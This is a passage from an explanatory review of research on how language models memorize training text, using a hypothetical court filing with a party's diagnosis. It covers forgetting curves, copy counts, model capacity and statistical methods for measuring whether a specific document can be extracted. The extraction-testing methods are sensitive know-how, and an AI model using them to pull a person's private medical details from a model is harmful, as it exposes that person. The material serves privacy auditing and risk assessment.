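Chang and colleagues measured the effect of an exposure on OLMo, another family of open models. They restored the optimizer from the original training run, used the original batch size of about 4 million tokens, and inserted passages about invented people and places. The model trained on 40 passages once, on another 40 ten times word for word, and on 40 more ten times in different paraphrases. At each step they measured the log probability of short phrases from the passages.

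A single exposure immediately raised the log probability of the exact sentence, with a smaller gain for a paraphrase and the smallest for a conclusion that combined several sentences. These gains then faded. When a passage was repeated, the first exposure raised its log probability the most. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more than the one with 1 billion, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion.

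This last result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of text after repeated injections, but both can be true. A better-trained model gives the right tokens a higher probability to begin with, so the same gain in probability makes more of them the model's top prediction.

To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues tracked R, the share of the peak gain that remains. It falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

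change in R ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of steps since the peak, and a is the speed of forgetting. In the 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens of training, a was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word, so each tenfold increase in steps removed a quarter of the peak gain. On the fitted line, about 60% of the gain was left after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. The line reaches zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens.

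In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 105 billion is less than 1%. If the line held, almost every document in such a corpus would have lost its whole gain by the end of training, though a falling learning rate makes text near the end fade more slowly. But the experiment followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the point where the gain reaches zero is extrapolated far beyond the data. The fading speeds were also fitted to passages with ten exposures, and a single exposure might fade differently. Wei and colleagues found a small but positive membership signal for texts they had inserted once, which suggests that some of the gain survives on average.

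Smaller batches increased the initial gain but also made it fade faster. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the extrapolated point at which the gain reached zero for the same kind of passage fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. They suggest that a model can't learn a fact if it forgets each exposure before the next. A document that appears only once provides no second exposure, unless other documents contain the same facts.

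### Fading from view without disappearing

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) define forgetting by whether an attack still works. They trained a language model with 110 million weights for one epoch and added a single batch of canaries made of random tokens, with 1 to 100 copies of each. They then ranked each canary by loss among similar strings the model had not seen. A canary in the middle of the ranking scores 1, and the score rises by one each time the rank halves. Scores reached about 2, around the top quarter of the ranking, and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps, in a run of about 83,000 steps.

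Whether a training example counts as forgotten depends on the attack used to test for it. Jagielski and colleagues added pictures to the training of image classifiers ten times each and tracked the model's accuracy on them. After 20,000 steps accuracy had levelled off, which suggested complete forgetting, but when a membership test flagged a picture as training data, it was still right about 70% of the time.

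They also tested an attacker who knows the whole training set and the exact order of the batches. This attacker can rerun the training with and without one example and see which version matches the real model. The attack was 97% accurate on a simple classifier, even 95 epochs after the example was last used. Later training hides an example's effect among many others but does not strictly erase it. Only the developer could realistically attempt such a rerun for the filing.

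Models also forget some memorized text less readily. Eichin and colleagues compared memorized sequences that had more than five copies in Pythia's training data with those that had five or fewer. Training on other data tended to raise the loss on the heavily copied sequences, so they needed repeated exposures to stay memorized, but on average it had little effect on the rare ones.

Interference also had little effect on rare sequences that the model had not memorized, so escaping it is not enough for memorization. The gradients of the memorized sequences lined up better with the weight changes they produced. Under plain gradient descent, the two point in the same direction, a cosine of 1, but Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which can change its direction. The cosine was about 0.25 for rare memorized sequences and 0.18 for the other rare ones. This suggests that some rare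 text is easier for a model to memorize. It doesn't show that one exposure is enough, because "rare" here allows five exact copies and any number of near-copies, and Eichin and colleagues simulated the training steps from saved checkpoints.

### Why distinctive text is harder to reproduce

The one-step formula implies that surprising text should move the loss most. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When the correct token has probability p, the gradient pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. The party's unusual account of the illness therefore produces larger gradients than the certificate of service.

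Jagielski and colleagues found in image experiments that models also take longer to forget surprising examples, meaning pictures that were hard for a fully trained model. For the simple task of estimating an average, they proved an upper limit on how detectable one early example remains. This limit shrinks in proportion to the number of later steps and is higher for examples far from the rest of the data.

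However, a large fall in a token's loss may not change the model's output, as with the party's rare surname earlier, while a smaller fall on another token can. Suppose that one exposure doubles the odds of two tokens. The first rises from a probability of 0.4 to 0.57 and overtakes a rival that started at 0.5, so greedy decoding now picks it. Its loss falls by 0.36. The second, which begins the surname, has a larger fall in loss, 0.69, but its probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.002, so greedy decoding still doesn't pick it.

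Huang and colleagues found the same split when they injected passages repeatedly. Loss fell faster on shuffled text than on ordinary text, but the models usually reproduced less of the shuffled text. They think a model stores information about only some of the tokens in a passage and fills in the rest from its general knowledge of language, which doesn't help when the tokens are in random order. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports a related pattern, using a measure of how complex a text is to a model. Models memorized simpler text more readily, especially when they saw it only a few times, and rarely memorized complex text without repetition.

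The training objective also matters. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) mixed the standard loss with a sharpened version that exaggerates differences between probabilities. If one token is twice as probable as another, sharpening makes it 1,024 times as probable. The sharpened loss is large while another token is ahead of the correct one and close to zero once the correct token has a clear lead, so it mainly trains the model to rank the correct token first, which is what greedy decoding tests.

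For texts that occurred once in the training data, the loss on the suffix was 3.42 with the standard objective, 3.18 with the sharpened loss at a weight of 0.3, and 2.94 at a weight of 0.6. Zhang and Emami don't give the same figures for texts outside the training data, so some of the drop may come from a change in how the models predict all text. They also compared passages of common tokens with passages of rare tokens. A weight of 0.8 lowered the loss by 7.07 on the rare-token passages and by 5.19 on the common-token passages, but the loss was still higher on the rare-token passages.

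## How copies, model size and corpus size change the risk

The small models researchers have tested most closely usually memorize little from a single exposure. Whether another model would memorize as little of the filing depends on how many copies are in the corpus, how large the model is and how much other text it trains on.

### The log-linear pattern

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how the number of copies and model size affect extraction from four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion weights. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. They grouped passages by their number of copies in the Pile and ran the discoverable-extraction test on the last 50 tokens of each passage.

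The share of passages that the models completed rose nearly log-linearly with model size, by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The number of copies and the length of the prompt had similar effects. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-Neo had therefore memorized most of what it reproduced.

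The 19-point slope comes from a sample chosen to over-represent heavily copied text. Model size makes much less difference, in percentage points, for ordinary text. In a random sample of the Pile, with 950 tokens of prompt, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages and the smallest 4%.

The groups also started at two copies, so the line provides no direct evidence about text that appeared only once. Carlini and colleagues concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text inserted once, but expected much larger models to memorize many passages with only a few copies.

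Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests on other model families. Larger models again memorized more, but the amounts differed widely between families. A T5 model with 3 billion weights, which learns by filling in deleted words, reproduced 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while the GPT-Neo model closest in size reproduced 53.6%. OPT, a family from Meta, trained on a corpus that overlaps with the Pile, yet its 66-billion-weight model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether OPT's lower share was due to careful preparation of the data or small differences in its content.

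T5 was also an exception to the pattern that passages with more copies are reproduced more often. It reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because the first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict. In any study that counts copies in an existing corpus, passages with different numbers of copies also differ in content. A software licence, for example, has more copies than a court filing but also different wording, and either difference might make it easier to memorize.

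### Why Hubble inserts texts at random

Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to separate the two. The main set has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion weights), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens) and content (with or without inserted texts). They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256.

With enough texts in each group, those inserted 16 times are on average as long, odd and predictable as those inserted once or never. If a model does better on the 16-copy group by more than chance would explain, the extra copies are the cause. The texts with zero copies show what the model can guess without having trained on them. This baseline is needed because training on hundreds of biographies in one format also makes a model better at predicting unseen biographies in that format, as happened with Hubble's models.

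The copy counts would be wrong if the corpus already contained the texts, so Wei and colleagues searched it for long matches and removed 7,540 documents. For benchmark questions, which are often short, they dropped any question that already appeared in the corpus. They placed each inserted text between two ordinary documents and never cut one in half. All the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. To check whether the different kinds of text affected each other, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-weight models, each with only one kind of material (copyright, privacy or test questions). These matched the model trained on all three kinds.

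Random insertion gives stronger evidence for the effect of copies than for the effects of model size, corpus size and timing. Researchers estimate the effect of copies by comparing thousands of texts within one model, but they estimate the other effects by comparing training runs, usually with a single run for each setting.

### Membership scores by number of copies

The membership tests give the most exact figures for each number of copies. All four tests use only the target model's probabilities, without the extra models that Hayes and colleagues trained. For three models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table gives the lowest and highest of the twelve AUCs, which come from running four tests each on book passages, synthetic biographies and exam questions. The control model never trained on the inserted texts, so its scores show how far the groups differ by chance.

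| Copies | 8 billion weights | 1 billion weights | Control, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.48–0.52 |
| 4 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.48–0.51 |
| 16 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.53–0.72 | 0.47–0.52 |
| 64 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.46–0.54 |
| 256 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.55 |

At one copy, the larger model's scores overlap with chance. On the book passages, the simplest test, which uses only the loss, has an AUC of 0.539 in the trained model and 0.522 in the control. More than half of the apparent signal therefore comes from how the passages happened to be split into groups. But the trained model scores higher than the control in all twelve comparisons, by 0.016 to 0.071. These comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same three sets of texts, but they suggest that a single copy has a small real effect. The 1-billion-weight model shows no clear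 effect until four copies.

Over the range in the table, having eight times as many weights raised the loss test's AUC about as much as having four times as many copies. The smaller model at 64 copies has AUCs of 0.73, 0.93 and 0.75 on the three kinds of text, while the larger model at 16 copies has 0.73, 0.90 and 0.86. The smaller model's AUCs at 16 copies are also similar to the larger model's at four.

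A model's depth also matters. Wei and colleagues trained versions of the 1-billion-weight model with half and twice the number of layers, keeping the total number of weights about the same. The deeper versions memorized slightly more.

### More text, and where in training the copies fall

Both 8-billion-weight models trained on the same inserted texts, but one trained on five times as much other text. On nearly every task, that model's memorization rose more slowly as the number of copies increased. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to lower the risk.

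Forgetting between exposures probably explains part of dilution. Sixteen copies spread over 100 billion tokens are about 6 billion tokens apart, and over 500 billion they are about 31 billion apart. A single copy has no later exposure to refresh it, so its effect depends on how much training follows. Chang and colleagues' fitted line for forgetting, described earlier, reached zero after about 105 billion tokens. If the same line applied to Hubble, a single copy anywhere in the smaller corpus would still have some effect at the end of training, but about four in five single copies in the larger corpus would have none. The weak average signal at one copy in the table could then come mostly from texts seen near the end. This estimate is rough because Chang and colleagues used a different model and larger batches.

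Wei and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed when they enlarged the corpus. A developer who adds more websites to a real corpus may also add a second copy of the filing, which would work against the dilution.

To test the effect of timing, six more models with 1 billion weights were trained on 100 billion tokens, with the inserted texts confined to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. In saved checkpoints, memorization rose while the copies were arriving, peaked once the model had trained on all of them, and then declined, even for texts with 256 copies.

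A model trained with all the copies in the last quarter of the run memorized more than one trained with the copies spread throughout. This comparison mixes two effects, because copies confined to the last quarter are both later and closer together. Comparing the first quarter with the last keeps the spacing the same, but it still doesn't completely isolate forgetting. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so text near the end was followed by fewer and smaller updates.

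The position of the filing's one copy in the training order could affect the risk as much as a few extra copies would. A developer who saves a curated legal collection for the end of training would raise the risk for every document in it.

### Court cases and biographies

The inserted texts included real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the closest match in Hubble to the invented filing. Another research team had already marked the personal details in these records for work on anonymization. Wei and colleagues inserted only the opening sentences about the applicant, the person bringing the case, so the experiment doesn't cover the long accounts of events that follow.

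Each test prompted the model with all the inserted text before a personal detail, and the model had to generate the detail. No test used less context, because the marked details were hard to turn into standard questions. For instance, a date in a judgment may be a birth date or the date of an arrest.

For prompts with this much context, Wei and colleagues report accuracy close to 100% at 16 copies in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens. They graph the court-case results at other copy counts but don't state a figure for one copy. Any rate at one copy would need to be compared with the rate at zero copies, because a model can predict some details from the surrounding text alone. For example, Hubble models that never trained on the synthetic biographies could often predict a person's nationality from the name.

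Each synthetic biography gives seven details about an invented person: nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, e-mail address, occupation and a random 32-character identifier. Wei and colleagues asked for each detail in two ways, by having the model generate it and by having it choose from 10 candidates (15 for e-mail addresses). They combined these tests with the different amounts of context described earlier:

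| What the attacker supplies | Possible tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the text before and after the detail | Choice | Up to 100% with exact copies |
| All the text before the detail | Choice or generation | Close to 100% at 16 copies |
| Name and nationality | Choice or generation | Lower, usually falling for details later in the biography |
| Name alone | Choice or generation | Much lower |

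Choosing from a list of diagnoses was easier than generating one, so an attacker with a shortlist of likely diagnoses has a better chance than one who asks an open question.

The identifier is the clearest case of a detail that the model had stored but that some prompts could not extract. The model could generate it after the full preceding text and pick it from a list, but never produced it from the name alone, completing the prompt with a generic statement instead. Occupations were also hard to extract. Even for heavily copied biographies, the model chose the right occupation from the name and nationality less than half the time, although it chose most other details almost perfectly. Every kind of prompt could extract e-mail addresses, perhaps because an address can contain part of the person's name. In the sample biography, Dora Sloan's address begins with "dora". A diagnosis has no such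 link to the patient's name, so extracting it may be more like extracting an occupation than an e-mail address.

Varied wording again made facts easier to extract. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-weight model on paraphrases of the biographies, wording each copy differently. With the most context, its accuracy was 89%, against 100% for the model trained on exact copies. With the name alone and many copies, it did better than the exact-copy model. This supports the earlier suggestion that differently worded accounts of the illness would help the employer more than identical copies of the motion. However, the advantage depended on model size, and a 1-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details.

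A model can also link a person to information that no document states. Wei and colleagues added conversations written by people playing a character to the corpus, then gave the model a description of the character that had never been in the corpus. With 64 copies of a conversation, the 8-billion-weight model picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to pick the description from the username, its accuracy was close to guessing. If the filing described symptoms without naming the illness, someone trying to get the illness from the party's name would face this second, harder task.

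### What one copy changed

The clearest evidence that a single exposure can have a measurable effect comes from benchmark questions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question with its answer raised accuracy on three benchmarks. In PopQA, the model writes answers to short factual questions. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA, the better of two ways to do a physical task. The gains were small, but each question appeared in only one document of a few dozen words.

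These tests are unusually sensitive because a slight fall in loss can change which of two almost equally probable answers ranks higher. Many PopQA answers probably also appear elsewhere in the corpus in other words, so the inserted copy may have strengthened a fact that the model had partly learned. If the filing is the only source of the party's diagnosis, the model could not have partly learned it from other documents.

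The gains also depended on whether Wei and colleagues tested the models in the same format they had used in training. For WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a sentence refers to, they inserted some questions into the training data as multiple choice and others as completed sentences. When tested in the other format, the models did worse on questions they had trained on than on new ones.

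Getting a model to reproduce a whole passage takes many more copies than shifting its choice between answers. Wei and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of recent Wikipedia passages and asked for the next 100. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies clearly lowered the loss, but exact reproduction did not rise until 16 copies. If this model had seen the filing only once, a paralegal who prompted it with the opening page would probably extract nothing, even if the model's loss on the filing were slightly lower.

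### How much a model can hold

A different approach is to ask how much a model could memorize at most. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits. A text to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to write down with that model's help. The amount the model has memorized of a text x is then

memorized bits = log₂ [p(x), trained model] − log₂ [p(x), reference model]

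or zero if that is negative. The reference model stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question, so the formula does not count a correct guess at a common phrase as memorization.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small GPT-2-style models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The models memorized everything when there were few sequences. With more sequences, the total memorized rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, and the average across models was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

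Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per weight using synthetic facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method on a different family of transformers, with random labels, and got 0.78 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights, so applying 3.6 to models with billions of weights is an extrapolation.

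With that caution, the average for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens is easy to work out:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0019 bits per token

The filing's 3,000 tokens would get about 5.8 bits. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the filing carries about 8,700 bits, so the average share is less than a thousandth of that. Memory used for heavily copied text leaves even less for the average document that appears only once.

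An average that small doesn't rule out that the model memorized all of a particular document, such as the filing. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold about 3.3 million documents like the filing in full, and nothing from the others. The corpus has room for 5 billion documents of that length, so about one in 1,500 would be completely memorized with the average unchanged.

A single sensitive fact also takes far fewer bits to store than a document. Picking one diagnosis from 10,000 equally likely ones takes about 13 bits, a little over twice the filing's average share. If the model stored mainly a few surprising words, it could retain the diagnosis without being able to reproduce a single paragraph.

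Morris and colleagues found that models memorize real text unevenly. They trained a model with 20 million weights on more deduplicated English web text than it could memorize. It memorized the passages with the rarest words most. One of these was a line of Japanese that had ended up in the English data, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. The line appeared only once in the data, but judging by their training settings, the model made thousands of passes over it. The example shows that memorization can concentrate on an unusual text that has no duplicates, but it doesn't show that one pass is enough.

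Morris and colleagues also compared extraction from training text with extraction from new text. Once the deduplicated training set was large enough, the models completed both at nearly the same rate, and the researchers attribute all the remaining successes to general prediction. This is reassuring for typical singletons, but they tested only 10,000 new passages, too few to detect an excess of one real extraction in 100,000.

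Their formula for membership tests also applies only to averages. It predicts that a test based on loss will do no better than chance on the average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. They checked the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

### The distance to the largest models

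Hubble's larger corpus is a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and its larger model is small compared with commercial models. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, the largest models already had more than 200 times as many weights as the 6-billion-weight model they tested. Developers who scale up usually increase the size of both the model and the corpus, and in Hubble these changes have opposite effects on the risk.

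One way to compare models is by their capacity per training token. Hubble's larger model has about 0.06 bits per token when trained on the larger corpus, 30 times as much as an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A 400-billion-weight model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have about 0.1. By this measure, the 400-billion-weight model has more room per document than any Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, even though its corpus is far bigger.

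The relationship between model size and copies supports the same conclusion. If eight times the weights continued to have the same effect as four times the copies, a model with about 500 billion weights would respond to one copy as Hubble's larger model responds to 16, with membership AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This estimate assumes a corpus of only 500 billion tokens and extrapolates from two model sizes to a model 64 times larger than the bigger one. A corpus 30 times larger would lower the AUCs again, but Hubble's two corpus sizes are too few to predict by how much.

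## How to test whether one particular document can be extracted

Results from other models and documents give only a rough idea of how likely a particular document is to be extracted. A tester who has both the document and the model can measure this directly. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each passage, then compares it with the probabilities for similar passages the model never trained on.

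### The probability of a whole passage

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a suffix of 50 tokens, y₁ to y₅₀, the generation probability is

q = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the suffix.

The tester can find q without generating any text. In the method from Hayes and colleagues' work on probabilistic extraction, the tester feeds the true text to the model and, at each position, records the probability of the actual next token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of q. To check their method, Hayes and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, and found that the true text appeared as often as calculated.

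The value of q depends on the sampling settings. Researchers often use top-40 sampling, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If one token of the passage falls outside the top 40, as a rare surname with a probability of 1 in 1,000 easily could, q is exactly zero. The tester should use the settings that the model's real users have, or try several.

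### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt is independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. Solving for the number of attempts gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

When q is small, a 95% chance of success requires an n of about 3/q. The table applies this to a 50-token passage from the filing's account of the illness. The average is a geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every token had it.

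| Average probability per token | Generation probability | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |
| 0.3 | about 10⁻²⁶ | about 4 × 10²⁶ |

At 1,000 attempts a second, 210,000 attempts would take three and a half minutes, and the attempts in the last row would take about a million times the age of the universe.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend particular values of n and p. A developer might accept users extracting a stock phrase in a few attempts, but not someone's phone number. Developers can also limit how many attempts each user gets.

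### Why one greedy attempt undercounts

Hayes and colleagues give an example from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model in which greedy decoding fails because of a single token. The 37th token of the true suffix was the second most probable, and every other token was the most probable. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong 37th token and did not return to the true suffix, but top-40 sampling produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. By the formula above, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

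The undercount was large for 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion weights, while top-40 sampling could extract 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

A greedy test can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. On the 2.8-billion-weight model, a user would need about 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate, if an email counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing in those attempts.

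When greedy decoding fails, its output may still look right. In another of their examples, the greedy continuation put a Japanese handball player in the 1984 Olympics, while the true text had 1988. A similar error with the filing could produce a fluent paragraph with the wrong diagnosis.

More attempts don't fully solve this problem for the employer. Suppose that 49 tokens of a passage each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that identifies the illness has a probability of 0.01. About 490 attempts give a 95% chance of producing the true passage at least once, but the true passage would appear only about three times, among hundreds of versions naming other illnesses. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check sensitive strings by other means, as a thief can with a credit card number, but the employer may have no way to check a diagnosis.

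### Comparing with text the model never saw

A high generation probability doesn't prove that the model memorized anything. If a diagnosis is three tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.3, the model has a 95% chance of producing it at least once in 110 attempts. But it might be just as likely to produce the diagnosis in a motion it never trained on, because the preceding paragraph lists the symptoms.

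Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that contains a text and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training texts and 70.6% of 3,000 texts from after its training cutoff. The researchers got a similar result with a published method that searches for unusual prompts to make a model produce a chosen sentence. After making some changes to the method's code, they found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt contained several words from the sentence.

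Their solution is to run the same test on matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model can't have trained on. When the tested texts are a sample from a larger collection, they use a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranking:

1. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α, which is the chance of wrongly claiming that the model memorized a text it never saw.
2. Collect N controls by the same rule as the texts to be tested, matching their source, format and length.
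3. Compute each control's generation probability, using the same kind of prompt and the same sampling settings.
4. Multiply α by N + 1, round down to get K, and use the Kth-highest control probability as the threshold.
5. Claim memorization only for texts whose probability is above the threshold.

If the model never saw the tested text, and the text comes from the same source as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. Only a text in the top K places leads to a claim, so the chance of a false claim is at most K/(N + 1). With 5,000 controls and α at 0.1%, K is 5. The number of controls also limits how low a false-positive rate the test can guarantee. With 99 controls, the lowest is 1%.

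### What the controls change on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried this on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was the 50 tokens before the suffix.

With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The controls show that a rate of 1.84% can occur without memorization (the false-positive floor), so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rate was 0.74% and the floor was 0.04%. That 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

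Greedy decoding reproduced far fewer long suffixes than short ones, but a long match is much stronger evidence of memorization. To keep false positives to about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a generation probability above 0.95, because the model could predict some of the controls almost perfectly. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold was about 9 in a million. Net of the false-positive rate, the model had detectably memorized 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Wikipedia text is copied widely, so these figures are not estimates for text with a single copy.

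Errors in the controls can bias the result in either direction. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest threshold from 0.44% to 3.06%, so contaminated controls make the test undercount memorized texts. Controls that are harder to predict than the tested texts set the threshold too low, so predictable text passes as memorized.

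### A census of one document

The conformal guarantee applies to a text drawn at random from a collection. To measure how much of one fixed document a model memorized, Cooper and colleagues use a method they call a census. They slide a window along the document, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the suffix, and compute the probability of each suffix. They do the same for a control document and set the threshold at its highest suffix probability, rounded up to the next power of ten. The result is the share of the document's characters that fall in at least one suffix above the threshold.

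Cooper and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data, pairing each with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. For example, the control for *The Da Vinci Code* is Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. A new book can still quote old text. The control for *The Hunger Games* repeats lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they removed such passages before setting the threshold. This threshold has no false-positive rate because it is the highest value they measured in one other book.

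The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.38. The passage in the last row of the earlier table has an average of 0.3, so it would count as memorized under the lowest threshold but not the highest.

The earlier 68.5% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* comes from this census. By the same measure, the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorized a single passage of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

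Most of the memorized text could not practically be extracted. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, a 95% chance of extracting a passage requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Sampling would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the threshold and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. This distinction may also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that copyright law will probably treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward.

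Beam search can take less compute than random sampling. It keeps many partial continuations at each step and extends the most probable ones. With about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that sampling would not reliably produce in 100,000 attempts. A query budget based on sampling alone can therefore understate what a skilled extractor could recover.

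A model sees passages from famous books more than once in training, because reviews, fan sites and unauthorised copies can repeat them many times. The same method can be used on the filing, but the 68.5% doesn't indicate how much of the filing a model would memorize.

### Can a model complete text that was never in its training data?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On* that completing a text doesn't prove it was in the training data. They trained models with 304 million to 2.8 billion weights and collected the training sequences that each model could complete. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. In a stricter version, they also deleted any sequence that shared even a short run of tokens with those sequences. The new models could still complete some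 of the deleted sequences.

Most of these were simple patterns or common text. The examples in the full paper include a sequence of calendar dates, an alphabet, and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the simpler form of the experiment on an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. Many of the memorized texts it started from were software licences and other boilerplate.

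In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on altered versions of a news article it had never seen. Some versions replaced many of the words with random tokens, and others changed the capitalization so that the tokens no longer matched the original. After about ten training steps, the model could complete the original article, although the altered versions shared only short runs of tokens with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a correct completion shows extraction only if there is also proof that the text was in the training data.

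Cooper and colleagues reply that the deletion experiment didn't remove near-duplicates. If a model trained on a slightly different copy of a passage from the US Constitution, completing the passage is memorization, not a counterexample. They also argue that the failures of one test don't discredit a different test that uses controls. A calendar would not pass their test, because the model would complete calendars from after its training cutoff just as well.

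This reply works well for the deletion experiment, where both patterns and near-copies could plausibly explain the result. It works less well for the scrambled article. Someone could call the scrambled versions near-duplicates, but they would not count as such under a rule that allows only a few edits. Here the two groups disagree about what it means for a text to be in the training data, though they agree that a correct completion is not enough on its own.

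For the filing, the dispute mainly affects what we can conclude from a successful test. If a model reproduces the account of the illness and comparable accounts in new filings score far lower, that is good evidence that the model trained on the account in some form. But the account could have come from the other side's brief rather than the motion.

### Choosing controls for the filing

Good controls for the filing would be motions of the same type, from the same court and docket site, filed after the model's training cutoff. They should be about the same length and, ideally, also describe an illness. Later motions in the same case would be poor controls, because lawyers often reuse their own text.

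The tester has to remove reused passages from the controls. The model could give a new motion's paragraph on the legal standard a probability close to 1, because so many old motions contain it. If that paragraph set the threshold, nothing in the filing could pass. A useful result would also leave out the filing's own standard paragraphs and report only the passages with the party's details.

A single control motion is also too short. A 3,000-token filing has at most 2,901 windows, far fewer than a novel, so the highest probability among them may be low by chance. That would make the threshold too lenient.

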